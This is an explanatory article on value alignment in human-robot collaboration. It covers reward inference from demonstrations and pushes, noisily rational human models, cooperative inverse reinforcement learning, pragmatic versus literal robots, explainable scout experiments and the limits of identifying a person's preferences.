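# Value alignment in human-robot collaboration

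## Robots that infer what people want

Value alignment in human-robot collaboration concerns robots that work beside people and have to find out how those people want the work done. For example, a robot arm might carry a mug of coffee across a table to a person, with an open laptop in between. The arm can go straight over the keyboard, or swing wide and arrive a few seconds later. It can hold the mug high or low, and pass close to the person's face or well clear of it. All of these motions deliver the coffee, but the right one depends on the person, who has not said which they prefer.

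Roboticists have used small variations of this example for years. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, had people push a real robot arm away from a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, rebuilt the scene in simulation, keeping the mug, the laptop and the person.

Conventionally, an engineer specifies the robot's objective in advance. This is harder than it looks, even for the mug. Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, points out that people's wishes vary with the individual, the surroundings and the task, and that even "close" means different things to different people, so listing everything that could matter may be impossible. The alternative is to have the robot estimate the objective from what people do, say and correct. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value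 Alignment*, describe the value-alignment problem as making a system's objectives match those of its users. In robotics, value alignment is how closely one robot's objectives match those of the person it works with.

### Scoring a path

A trajectory is a whole motion, a sequence of states from start to finish. A feature is some measurable aspect of it. Merker and colleagues use four for the mug: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, so that higher scores stand for what the person wants. Much of this literature uses the simplest kind, a weighted sum:

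R = θ·φ

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values, added up along the trajectory, and θ (theta) is the list of weights. The trajectory's score is the sum of each feature value multiplied by its weight. The robot can measure φ but can't directly observe the person's weights, θ. In reward inference, the robot tries to estimate them.

To get from behaviour to weights the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's wishes produce what they do. Assuming that people always pick the best option would be fragile, because a single clumsy demonstration would rule out the truth. The usual choice is to treat people as noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often than worse ones:

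P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β·R)

The number β (beta) sets how reliable the person is. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, their probability of choosing the best path approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues trace the rule to the psychologist Duncan Luce's work on choice. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every score, so the scale has to be fixed, and Merker and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

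Suppose there are only two paths and two features, clearance from the laptop and speed, each running from 0 to 1. The long path has a clearance of 1 and a speed of 0, and the short path has a clearance of 0 and a speed of 1. Under hypothesis A, the person wants the mug kept away from the laptop, so all the weight is on clearance, and the long path scores 1 and the short path 0. Under hypothesis B, the person wants speed, and the scores swap. Before observing the person, the robot gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, called its prior, and β is 2. The person then demonstrates the long path.

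- If A is true, the chance of seeing that is e² / (e² + e⁰), or 7.39 / 8.39, about 0.88.
- If B is true, the chance is e⁰ / (e² + e⁰), about 0.12.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by these chances and rescales the results to add up to 1. With an even prior, the probability of A is 0.88. After a second long path, the same calculation starts from 0.88 for A and 0.12 for the alternative. The products are 0.88 × 0.88 and 0.12 × 0.12, which rescale to a probability of about 0.98 for A.

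The robot's confidence depends on its assumptions as much as on the demonstrations. If the robot had started with a 10 per cent probability for A, the same two long paths would have raised it to 0.45 and then 0.86. With β at 0.5, which models a much sloppier demonstrator, one long path raises an even prior only to 0.62. One long path followed by one short path leaves an even prior at 0.5 because the two cancel out, whereas a model with no noise would give the pair zero probability under either hypothesis.

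Most people care about both clearance and speed. Someone who puts 0.6 of the weight on clearance and 0.4 on speed would, at β = 2, choose the long path only about 60 per cent of the time, and neither A nor B describes them. Working systems therefore spread probability over the whole range of weights. They also have to consider far more than two paths. Merker and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories for each simulated scene to approximate the unlimited number available to a real arm, and estimated the weights by sampling.

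### Kinds of input

A full demonstration is only one way for a person to give evidence about θ.

| Input | With the mug | What it tells the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person guides the arm along the whole route | This route scores well against all the others they could have shown |
| Push | The person shoves the moving arm away from the laptop | The route as bent by the push beats the one the robot had planned |
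| Comparison | The person watches two routes and picks one | The chosen route scores higher than the other |
| Instruction | The person says "keep away from the laptop" | Routes that fit the words score better, on average, than routes that fit other things they might have said |

Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that one formula covers all four kinds of input. Each input is a choice from a set of options, and each option corresponds to some robot motion, which the reward function can score. The noisily rational model then applies as before. Different kinds of evidence can be combined by multiplying their likelihoods, as with the two demonstrations, provided the pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the reward.

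The same treatment extends to behaviour that nobody meant as teaching. A person who hits the off switch could have done nothing instead, so the press is evidence that stopping at that moment was better than whatever the arm was about to do. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what people want, since someone took the trouble to line them up. For most inputs, however, the robot never observes the set of options the person chose from. It has to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inference worse.

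The push is the clearest example of what inference adds. Under impedance control, which Losey and colleagues call the most common response to physical contact, an arm gives way like a spring when someone pushes it and then returns to its planned path, even if that path passes over a laptop. Their alternative treats the push as evidence about θ and replans the rest of the motion. Ten people tried both versions on three tasks, one of which was to keep a cup away from a laptop. They pushed the learning arm less hard and for less time, and on a seven-point scale they rated its understanding of how they wanted the task done at 5.1, against 1.7 for the other arm. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the comparison was with an arm that could not learn, so the result establishes that pushes carry usable information but gives little evidence of how well ordinary users would fare.

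### What alignment is not

Reward inference is easy to confuse with goal inference, which estimates which of several targets a person wants right now, such as which cup to grasp. Goal inference matters most in shared autonomy, a form of control that combines the person's commands with the robot's own actions. In one experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people steered an arm towards a bite of food on a plate, and the system estimated from their joystick movements which bite they wanted. It did not estimate how they liked to be fed. In the mug example, the robot already knows the destination and has to infer how the person wants the mug to get there. An inferred reward should also carry over to later tasks, whereas a goal applies only until the current task ends. Losey and colleagues note that if someone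 has pulled the arm lower over one table, it will go lower over a second table too.

Doing a task well is different from knowing what a person wants, and the term "reward model" can mislead here. In current robotics it usually means a system that judges whether a robot has done a task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 of them. Using a description of the task, they judge such things as whether it is done, how far along it is, and which of two attempts went better. They take account of one person's preferred route only if someone includes it in that description. Even these narrower judgements are not yet reliable. Across 27 evaluators and 1,117 videos of real robots, moment-by-moment scores followed the course of an attempt more closely than the actual state of the task. Even a robot that passed every such test could take a route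 its owner dislikes, and one that knew the owner's wishes exactly could still drop the mug it was delivering.

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, now includes requirements for robots that share space with people. The Robot Report notes that these used to be in a separate document. Limits on the force and pressure a robot may exert if it hits someone are a central part of the requirements, according to *More safety for humans and machines*, an interview published by the sensor maker SICK. An arm can stay within those limits and still carry hot coffee over the keyboard. The scope of the standard's second part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), also excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person, so it doesn't cover some of the places where assistive arms work.

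### What changes when the learner has an arm

Developers also commonly use comparisons between two options to fit language models to human preferences, as Bıyık points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*. A user can ignore a bad sentence from a language model but can't undo a robot's spilling coffee on a laptop or a person, which limits what a robot may safely try while it learns. Merker and colleagues showed their participants simulated motions because running arbitrary ones on a real arm is unsafe without a filter. With a filter, however, people judge only acceptable behaviour, and a reward model fitted to those judgements tends to give too high a score to behaviour they would reject.

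Data are also scarce. According to Bıyık, developers typically collect hundreds of expert demonstrations to adapt a general-purpose robot model to a new task. Data about one person's preferences have to come mostly from that person, in whatever time they are willing to give. The research itself uses small samples, with ten participants in the pushing study and twelve for Merker and colleagues' questions about the mug.

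Robots can also harm people who never taught them anything. A robot arm can scald a visitor as easily as its owner. One of Bobu's examples of misalignment is a self-driving car whose model of the road did not include jaywalking pedestrians, with fatal results, and pedestrians are not the car's users. Inferring what one person wants from their behaviour does not settle whose wishes should count. Jeon and colleagues call combining several people's preferences ethically an open problem.

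### The argument from inference to alignment

Researchers use "value alignment" for both a result and a method. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) treats it as the degree to which the robot's and the person's goals line up within a task. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) treats it as a setting in which a machine infers a person's reward function through interaction so that it can help. Using this method does not by itself show that the robot's and the person's goals line up.

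The best-known source of this approach is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. He makes this precise as a game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person knows the payoff and the robot does not. One attraction is that a robot uncertain about what people want has no incentive to stop them from switching it off.

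Russell's principles are general, and a robot arm needs more. No single author states the full argument in the following form, but it is a fair reconstruction of what the robotics work relies on:

1. The person has an objective stable enough to infer.
2. The robot's features can express that objective.
3. The person's behaviour reveals it, through a human model that the robot knows.
4. People can supply enough input at an effort they will bear.
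5. People can see what the robot has inferred and correct it.
6. Acting on the inferred objective earns reliance that the robot deserves, and leaves people in control.

Therefore, a robot that infers its reward function from people comes to act on the objective they have.

Some of these premises matter more than others. A person who can see that the robot gives no weight to the laptop can correct the mistake even if a faulty human model caused it, so good ways of correcting the robot make up for some bad inference. Missing features are harder to make up for. If the robot has no measure of distance to the laptop, and nothing that stands in for one, no setting of the weights will keep the mug away from the laptop, no matter how many demonstrations the person gives.

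Philosophical criticism has mostly targeted the assumption that a person's objective is stable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as occasions arise, and that a reward function wrongly treats these preferences as complete and unchanging. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes the training of language models for treating preferences as static and alike across people. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one consideration against another. Carrying a mug is a very narrow task, so the objection applies much more strongly to a robot that runs a household. Losey and colleagues take a middle position, holding θ fixed within a task but granting that it may change from one day to the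 next.

Existing user studies cannot settle whether people have a stable objective, because the experimenters supplied one. Losey and colleagues chose the objective themselves and showed participants the path the robot should follow. Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from both the laptop and the person. Experimenters have a good reason to do this, since they cannot check an estimate against a wish that only the participant knows.

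*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a robot's representation of a task often fails to capture what people care about, and that researchers should work on this mismatch directly. The mug experiments mostly avoid the problem by giving the robot a list that already contains the right features. Language models can now propose such lists from a description of the task, which makes this assumption easier to meet but does not guarantee that the list includes a particular owner's unusual concern.

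Errors in a robot's model of the human can do damage that is easy to miss. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a demonstrator so busy keeping the cup upright that the distance to the laptop varies by accident. The standard model treats this variation as a sign that the person doesn't care about the distance. Jeon and colleagues caution that if the model is wrong, the robot may end up with a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. That is a serious concession from proponents of the method, because it makes the old approach of a fixed, hand-written objective the baseline to beat.

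Bıyık observes that picking the better of two motions is often easier than demonstrating one, but each answer carries so little information that the robot may need many of them to learn accurately what a person wants.

One reason to show people what a robot has inferred is practical. Sanneman and Shah argue that people will teach a robot faster if they know where the gaps in its understanding are. A robot's learning does not by itself show people what it has inferred. In Losey and colleagues' study, participants found a learning robot arm much more understanding than one that did not learn, but no easier to predict.

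Even a perfect estimate of θ would leave open questions about reliance and control. In Bhat's experiments, adapting to a person's values in real time improved trust when the robot lacked a good prior about them, a narrower finding than that alignment builds trust in general. People also may not want a robot to do everything for them, even if it does so correctly. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which users valued keeping control over how a robot helped them with physical tasks, and could feel that a fully autonomous helper took away some of their agency. A robot arm that always chose the right route but never let its owner steer could meet the first five premises and still fail the sixth.

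## Alignment as a two-way exchange between person and robot

The noisily rational model describes a person who acts as though the robot were not there, while the robot silently watches and infers the weights from the person's behavior. But people who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently. To teach the arm how to carry the mug, someone might take a much wider detour around the laptop than they would alone. A robot that treats this as normal behavior overestimates how much the person cares about clearance. A robot that works as a partner could take into account that the person is teaching. It could also show its own guesses, so that the person knows what still needs teaching.

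The third premise of the argument requires the robot to know a model of the human, so which description fits real people matters a good deal.

### A game with one informed player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalise Russell's proposal as a game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They see two flaws in having a robot just watch people and adopt the reward it infers. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward on the person's behalf. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently doesn't teach the robot well. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the robot try, even if its first attempt failed.

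The game has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, with one set of actions for the person and another for the robot
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, depending on what both of them do
- a reward that both players receive, with parameters θ that never change and that only the person observes
- a prior over θ and the starting state, which both players know
- a discount factor, which can make later rewards count for less

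At each step, the person and the robot both see the state of the world, act, and see what the other did. Because they share one reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

Solving the game means finding the pair of strategies with the highest expected reward. When both players hold private information, this is usually intractable because the computation can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Here the only private information is θ, which stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step the coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule of the form "if your θ is this, do that". The person applies the rule to their own θ, and the coordinator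 updates its estimate of θ from the resulting action. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of planning when part of the state is hidden. The robot can therefore act optimally while remembering only the current state and its current belief about θ.

With three possible human actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator still has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules to choose from at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. A more basic difficulty remains, because the optimal pair of strategies is the best that two players could do if they agreed on everything beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell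 and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed plan.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

Their main example involves office supplies. The person makes two items, which can be two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each. The weight on paperclips is θ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the weight on staples is 1 − θ, so the reward is

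R = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. An expert working alone would make two staples. The robot assumes it is watching such an expert, who would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. It starts out believing that every value of θ is equally likely, and responds as follows.

| The person makes | Worth to the person | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth to the person | Total |
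|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. The expert's choice correctly shows which item the person prefers, but it is badly misleading about how strongly they prefer it.

The person should switch from making two staples to making one of each once θ passes 41/92, about 0.446, because two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and one of each leads to 51. By symmetry, one of each stays better until θ reaches 51/92, about 0.554. A robot that expects this sees one of each and infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. It still makes 50 of each, so neither side has a reason to change. A robot that knew θ would switch at 4/9, about 0.444, so even with only three actions to choose from, the person gets almost as much as they would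 if the robot knew θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid with areas of high and low reward, using 500 random reward functions. In the example they illustrated, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that area's location. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas. Across all 500 functions, instructive demonstrations led to better estimates and better robot behaviour, whether the robot had three or ten features to learn. They worked best when the robot assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator. If the robot expected near-perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same path, and the demonstrator could not distinguish between them. Algorithms produced all these demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predicted that experienced users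 would also teach instructively, but they did not test this.

### Reading an action as a lesson

Fisac and colleagues put a more human player into the game. Their person is noisily rational, but what the person weighs up is the result the team can expect, including the effect of each action on the robot's belief:

P(action) ∝ exp(β·Q)

Q is the expected total reward after that action, given what the robot will then believe and do. A person who chooses this way is pedagogic because they pick informative actions when informing the robot will help. A robot that interprets actions on this assumption is pragmatic, like a listener who assumes the speaker chose what to say. The definition is circular because Q depends on how the robot interprets the action, which in turn depends on how people choose. A solution is a way for the person to choose actions and a way for the robot to interpret them that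 are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues compute it by working backwards from the end of the task.

In one cooking example, the person wants soup, but the robot starts out believing that they want salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only salad needs spinach, and only soup needs puréed tomatoes, which only the robot can make. On the second turn, the person waits. A robot that assumes the person acts like an expert working alone learns too little from this to revise its belief. From the same wait, the pragmatic robot infers that the dish is soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and it purées the tomatoes.

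With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair made the right dish 97 per cent of the time. The standard pair, an expert who ignores the robot's inferences and a robot that expects such an expert, did so 46 per cent of the time. At β = 1, which models a very erratic person, the figures were 29 and 24 per cent. Every cook was simulated and behaved exactly as the robot assumed, so the results show how much a person and robot could gain if that assumption were true.

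The person's and the robot's habits may also fit together in more than one way. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for red works if both sides expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention of matching the colors, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer it.

### When the person is not teaching

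*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens if the robot is wrong about whether the person is teaching it. A literal person only pursues the objective, and a literal robot assumes that people do so. In the paper's example, a robot has to learn from one walk whether the grass is off limits. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, whereas a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both take the pavement.

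Suppose a robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees someone walking on the pavement. A literal robot lowers the probability from 1/2 to 1/3. A pragmatic robot lowers it to zero because it assumes the person is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was teaching, the literal robot's conclusion is in the right direction but too weak. If the person was just walking, the pragmatic robot may have become certain of something false.

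Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, the ranking is:

1. teaching person, pragmatic robot
2. teaching person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pragmatic robot

The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher, so the first pair (teacher and pragmatic robot) does at least as well as the second (teacher and literal robot). Teaching is assumed to help a literal robot, or at least not to make it do worse, so the second pair does at least as well as the third (literal person and literal robot). The literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth (literal person and pragmatic robot).

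This worst-case result doesn't show how many people teach. If nearly everyone does, a pragmatic robot could still perform better on average. To test this, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier online experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved around a grid towards a goal. Each of three tile colours was either harmless or lost participants points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The others were told that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that the learner's points would be added to their bonus. These participants often crossed several harmless colours or looped over harmless tiles, which made their routes inefficient but helped show the learner which colours were harmless.

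As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. In simulation, where the teachers followed the model, the pragmatic robot did much better than the literal one. It lost this advantage only when real people gave the demonstrations. This is a serious problem for the 97 per cent figure, which also depends on simulated people who match the robot's model.

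Differences between people are part of the explanation. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70 per cent of those asked to teach. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's barely changed. That would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead, so people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

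A more accurate model of people may not help either, because predicting behaviour is different from inferring objectives. A model can become more accurate on actions that already make the objective clear and less accurate on the ambiguous ones, where the robot needs help. When Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixed model that fitted the demonstrations much better, its inferences did not improve. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports a better result for a related idea. A robot that estimated both how the person teaches and what they want made less serious mistakes than one that estimated only what they want. Given Milli and Dragan's result, though, estimating the teaching style won't reliably improve the robot's inferences.

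Their evidence is also limited. The participants believed they were teaching another person, and people may teach a robot more carefully, or less. The task was a game on a screen with eight possible answers.

### A case for the pragmatic robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that literal robots are also flawed, because people sometimes cannot correct them. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two four-block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is the person's turn. One shape needs a block at the side next, while the other needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

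Suppose the person wants the side-first shape, and the robot gives it a probability of 0.25. The person puts a block at the side. A perfect expert would do that every time for the side-first shape and half the time for the other, so Bayes' rule raises the probability only to 0.4, and the robot finishes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would have been worse, since that fits only the wrong shape. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the side-first shape is below 1/3, the person cannot prevent this mistake. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because the two goals share a best action.

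A pragmatic robot avoids this limit by considering why the person chose one placement over another. Someone who wanted the either-order shape would have a reason to put the block on top, which would make that goal clear, so a block at the side suggests the side-first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of tasks, including this one, a single round of such reasoning identifies the goal in one step and gives an optimal solution to the whole game. It also takes little computation, unlike earlier solutions. They argue that such a robot gives people more control over the outcome, however accurate its model of them is.

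That last claim is too strong. Someone who wants the either-order shape and isn't thinking about the robot will put the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong thing, where the literal robot in the example would have built the right one. People who know how a pragmatic robot interprets their actions can steer it more easily than a literal one, but people who don't know are also more likely to steer it by accident. The case for a pragmatic robot is therefore much stronger with practised users than with a visitor to the kitchen.

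Tests of assistance games with real people have only begun to address these doubts. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), people worked with a software assistant to build structures out of blocks in a virtual world. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate examples and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. Several were impressed that after they corrected it by breaking one or two wrong blocks, it would remove other wrong blocks itself. The ratings are good evidence that the game can produce a useful assistant, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from assuming that people teach.

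### Scouts that explain themselves

In the exchanges described so far, the person sends information and the robot receives it. But to teach well, a person has to know what the robot currently believes, and Fisac and colleagues assume that the person can work this out. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can do so in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, using a game called the Scout Exploration Game.

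The participant commands three robot scouts that must cross a mostly hidden map of 20 by 20 tiles. On the way, the scouts can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect gold. The participant receives percentages for how much each of these four goals matters, which the scouts do not see. The scouts start by assuming 25 per cent for each goal. In each round, every scout proposes a route, which the participant accepts or rejects. The scouts then update their estimate of the percentages and must act on it before proposing again, so the participant cannot steer them by rejecting everything until the right route comes up.

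The scouts learn from this feedback in two steps. First, they treat each answer as noisily rational, meaning that a person is more likely to accept a route if including it in the team's plan scores better than leaving it out. They move their estimate towards weights that make the observed answers more likely. In the second, pedagogic step, they assume that the person chose, from the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no answers, the one that would bring the estimate closest to the true weights. They therefore compare the update from the feedback they received with the average update they would have expected, and move the estimate further in the direction of the difference. Because the true weights are unknown, the scouts use the result of the first step in their place.

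Yuan and colleagues had the scouts propose what they currently thought was best rather than ask the most informative question available. Such questions tend to involve routes that the scouts are very unsure about, which can make the scouts look unreliable. The proposals also show the commander where the scouts' estimate has gone wrong. If all three scouts ignore a suspicious device that matters, the commander can see the mistake and reject the routes.

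The experiment varied only what the scouts said about their proposals. One group of participants saw the routes alone. A second also got a brief reason, such as that a route was among the top 1 per cent for saving time. A third got a full explanation, which added the drawbacks and how the scouts' estimate was changing, for example that a scout was prioritizing saving time over exploring and collecting. The system built these explanations from templates, chose among them by tracking how satisfied each participant had been with earlier ones, and shortened messages it had already given.

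The participants were students at two Californian universities. Of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during play. Yuan and colleagues removed these 19 and another 13 as statistical outliers, which left 135, with 45 in each group. They identified the outliers by alignment score, the outcome the study was measuring, so the published results probably look tidier than the full data would.

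Alignment here means agreement between two rankings of the four goals, measured by Kendall's τ. τ is 1 when the rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means three-quarters of the pairs of goals are in the same order in both rankings.

| | Routes only | Brief reason | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against the true values (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
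| Did participants' picture of the scouts' estimate improve? | No | Yes | Yes, and it was the most accurate |
| When that picture settled | Did not improve | 75% of the way through | Halfway through |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The scouts learned more from people who had received reasons, and the gap was there by a quarter of the way through the game. All three groups used the same learning algorithm, so the improvement must have come from better feedback. Compared with the brief explanation, the full one gave people a more accurate picture of the scouts, but it took about ten minutes longer and did not significantly improve what the scouts learned. People could only accept or reject, so a rough idea of the scouts' mistake may be all they could use. Trust did not differ across the groups, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that this may be because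 the scouts reached their destination whatever the participant did.

This is the best evidence so far that the exchange works in both directions, and it supports the fifth premise, that people can see what a robot has inferred and correct it. It does not address Milli and Dragan's objection. The scouts used the pedagogic step in every group, so the study cannot show whether that step helped or did harm. Yuan and colleagues also did not establish that better alignment led to better task performance, and left that question to later work.

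Because of the pandemic, the scouts were figures in a browser game. The game is a reasonable stand-in for supervising robots from a distance, as in bomb disposal, because a remote commander also sees a map and approves plans. It is a poor stand-in for working next to an arm that carries hot coffee, where the person has their hands full and must react while the arm is moving, and where a push is harder to interpret than a click on "reject". Both sides in the game also knew from the start which four things could matter, so the game doesn't test whether a robot has the right features.

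### Three meanings of "ongoing"

Many researchers now describe alignment as a process. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers, read 85 of them closely, and defined value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". Their search ended in November 2023 and one person did the coding, so the themes reflect one reader's judgement of a slightly older literature. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024), a review of more than 400 papers, criticizes much research for treating alignment as static and one-way. In the 2025 preprint of their review, McKinlay and colleagues add that most evaluations rely on simulations or proofs and that few studies involve people. This is largely true of the early work on assistance games.

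"Ongoing" can mean three things, however, and each asks something different of a robot.

Alignment can be ongoing in the sense that the robot keeps learning about a person whose wishes stay the same. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is ongoing only in this sense, because the person's reward parameters, θ, are fixed by definition and only the robot's belief about them changes. More evidence generally improves that belief if the robot's model of the person is right, and at some point the robot can stop asking.

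In the second sense, the person's understanding of the robot changes. Yuan and colleagues' participants gave more useful feedback once they could tell what the scouts believed. A newcomer and an experienced user can therefore give a robot the same push and mean different things by it, so a robot that uses one model of the human throughout will misread somebody. Milli and Dragan found this kind of variation between people. None of these studies measured how one person's teaching changes over weeks with a real robot.

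The third sense is that the person's values change, which contradicts the first premise. The more evidence the robot has of the old values, the longer it takes to learn the new ones. In the earlier example with two paths, each demonstration of the short path cancels one of the long path. If the person has shown the long path ten times and then decides that speed matters more, they have to show the short path ten times just to bring the robot back to even odds. Giving old evidence less weight would let the robot adapt faster, but it would also lose information that is still true.

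McKinlay and colleagues distinguish changes by how fast they happen. Society's values shift over years or centuries, and an individual's more quickly. The context can change between one decision and the next, as when a care robot turns from a patient to a relative in the next room. A change of context may not involve a change in values. If the robot's features include who is present, one fixed reward function can produce different behaviour with each person. The objective only looks unstable when that feature is missing. A robot's own behaviour may also alter what its user wants, a concern of research on coadaptive value alignment.

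The clearest progress has been on changes of goal, which are easier to detect. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents a cooking robot for people who switch recipes halfway. If someone who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate, the robot checks whether any plausible subset of their past actions still fits a single recipe. If none does, it infers a switch, works out which earlier steps are still useful, and chooses helpful actions that leave the person to do those that best reveal the new goal. With up to 30 recipes, it found the new goal faster than three other methods. But it relies on a complete list of the recipes a person might want. There is no such list for how much someone cares about the laptop, and under a noisily rational model, no single path rules out any answer.

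## What a person's behaviour does not reveal

When a person guides a robot's arm so that a mug of coffee goes the long way round a laptop, the robot can observe the path but not the reason for it. The person may care about the laptop. They may care about keeping the hot coffee away from their own body, which happens to be on the same side as the laptop, but the robot doesn't measure that distance. Or they may care about neither and have found the arm hard to move. The path looks the same in all three cases, and the robot can't always distinguish them even with more demonstrations.

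### Several rewards, one behaviour

The noisily rational model multiplies β by the reward, so choices can reveal only the product. Suppose the person cares only about clearance, which is 1 on the long path and 0 on the short one.

- With β = 2 and a weight of 1, the chance of the long path is e^(2×1) / (e^(2×1) + e⁰), about 0.88.
- With β = 1 and a weight of 2, it is e^(1×2) / (e^(1×2) + e⁰), also about 0.88.

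A reliable person who cares a little and an erratic one who cares a lot therefore behave identically, however long the robot watches.

Fixing the length of the weight vector sets the scale arbitrarily, so a wrong β can distort the trade-off between features. The person in the earlier example puts 0.6 of the weight on clearance and 0.4 on speed, and at β = 2 chooses the long path about 60 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 and makes the weights add up to 1 must use weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to match that rate. Suppose there is also a third path, with a clearance of 0.8 and a speed of 0.35. The person scores it at 0.62, slightly above the long path's 0.60, but the robot scores it at 0.665 and the long path at 0.70, so the robot takes the long path.

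The robot can't learn β and the weights together from the same behaviour alone, either. A β of −2 with a weight of −1 also gives 0.88, and describes a person who wants coffee over the keyboard but reliably picks the path they don't want. This is implausible, but the robot can rule it out only by assuming that people roughly pursue what they want, and that assumption has to come from outside the data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that preferring the simplest joint explanation is not enough to recover both.

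Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless. For example, adding a bonus for entering the space above the table and an equal penalty for leaving it (with an adjustment for discounting) would not change how the reward ranks ways of behaving. But such ambiguity is harmless only in the setting where the robot learned. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that if the discount rate or the physics changes, rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can lead to different behaviour, even if the human model was exactly right. This gives less reason to expect an inferred reward to carry over to new tasks. However, the result covers every conceivable reward, and the risk is probably smaller for a robot that weighs only four measurements.

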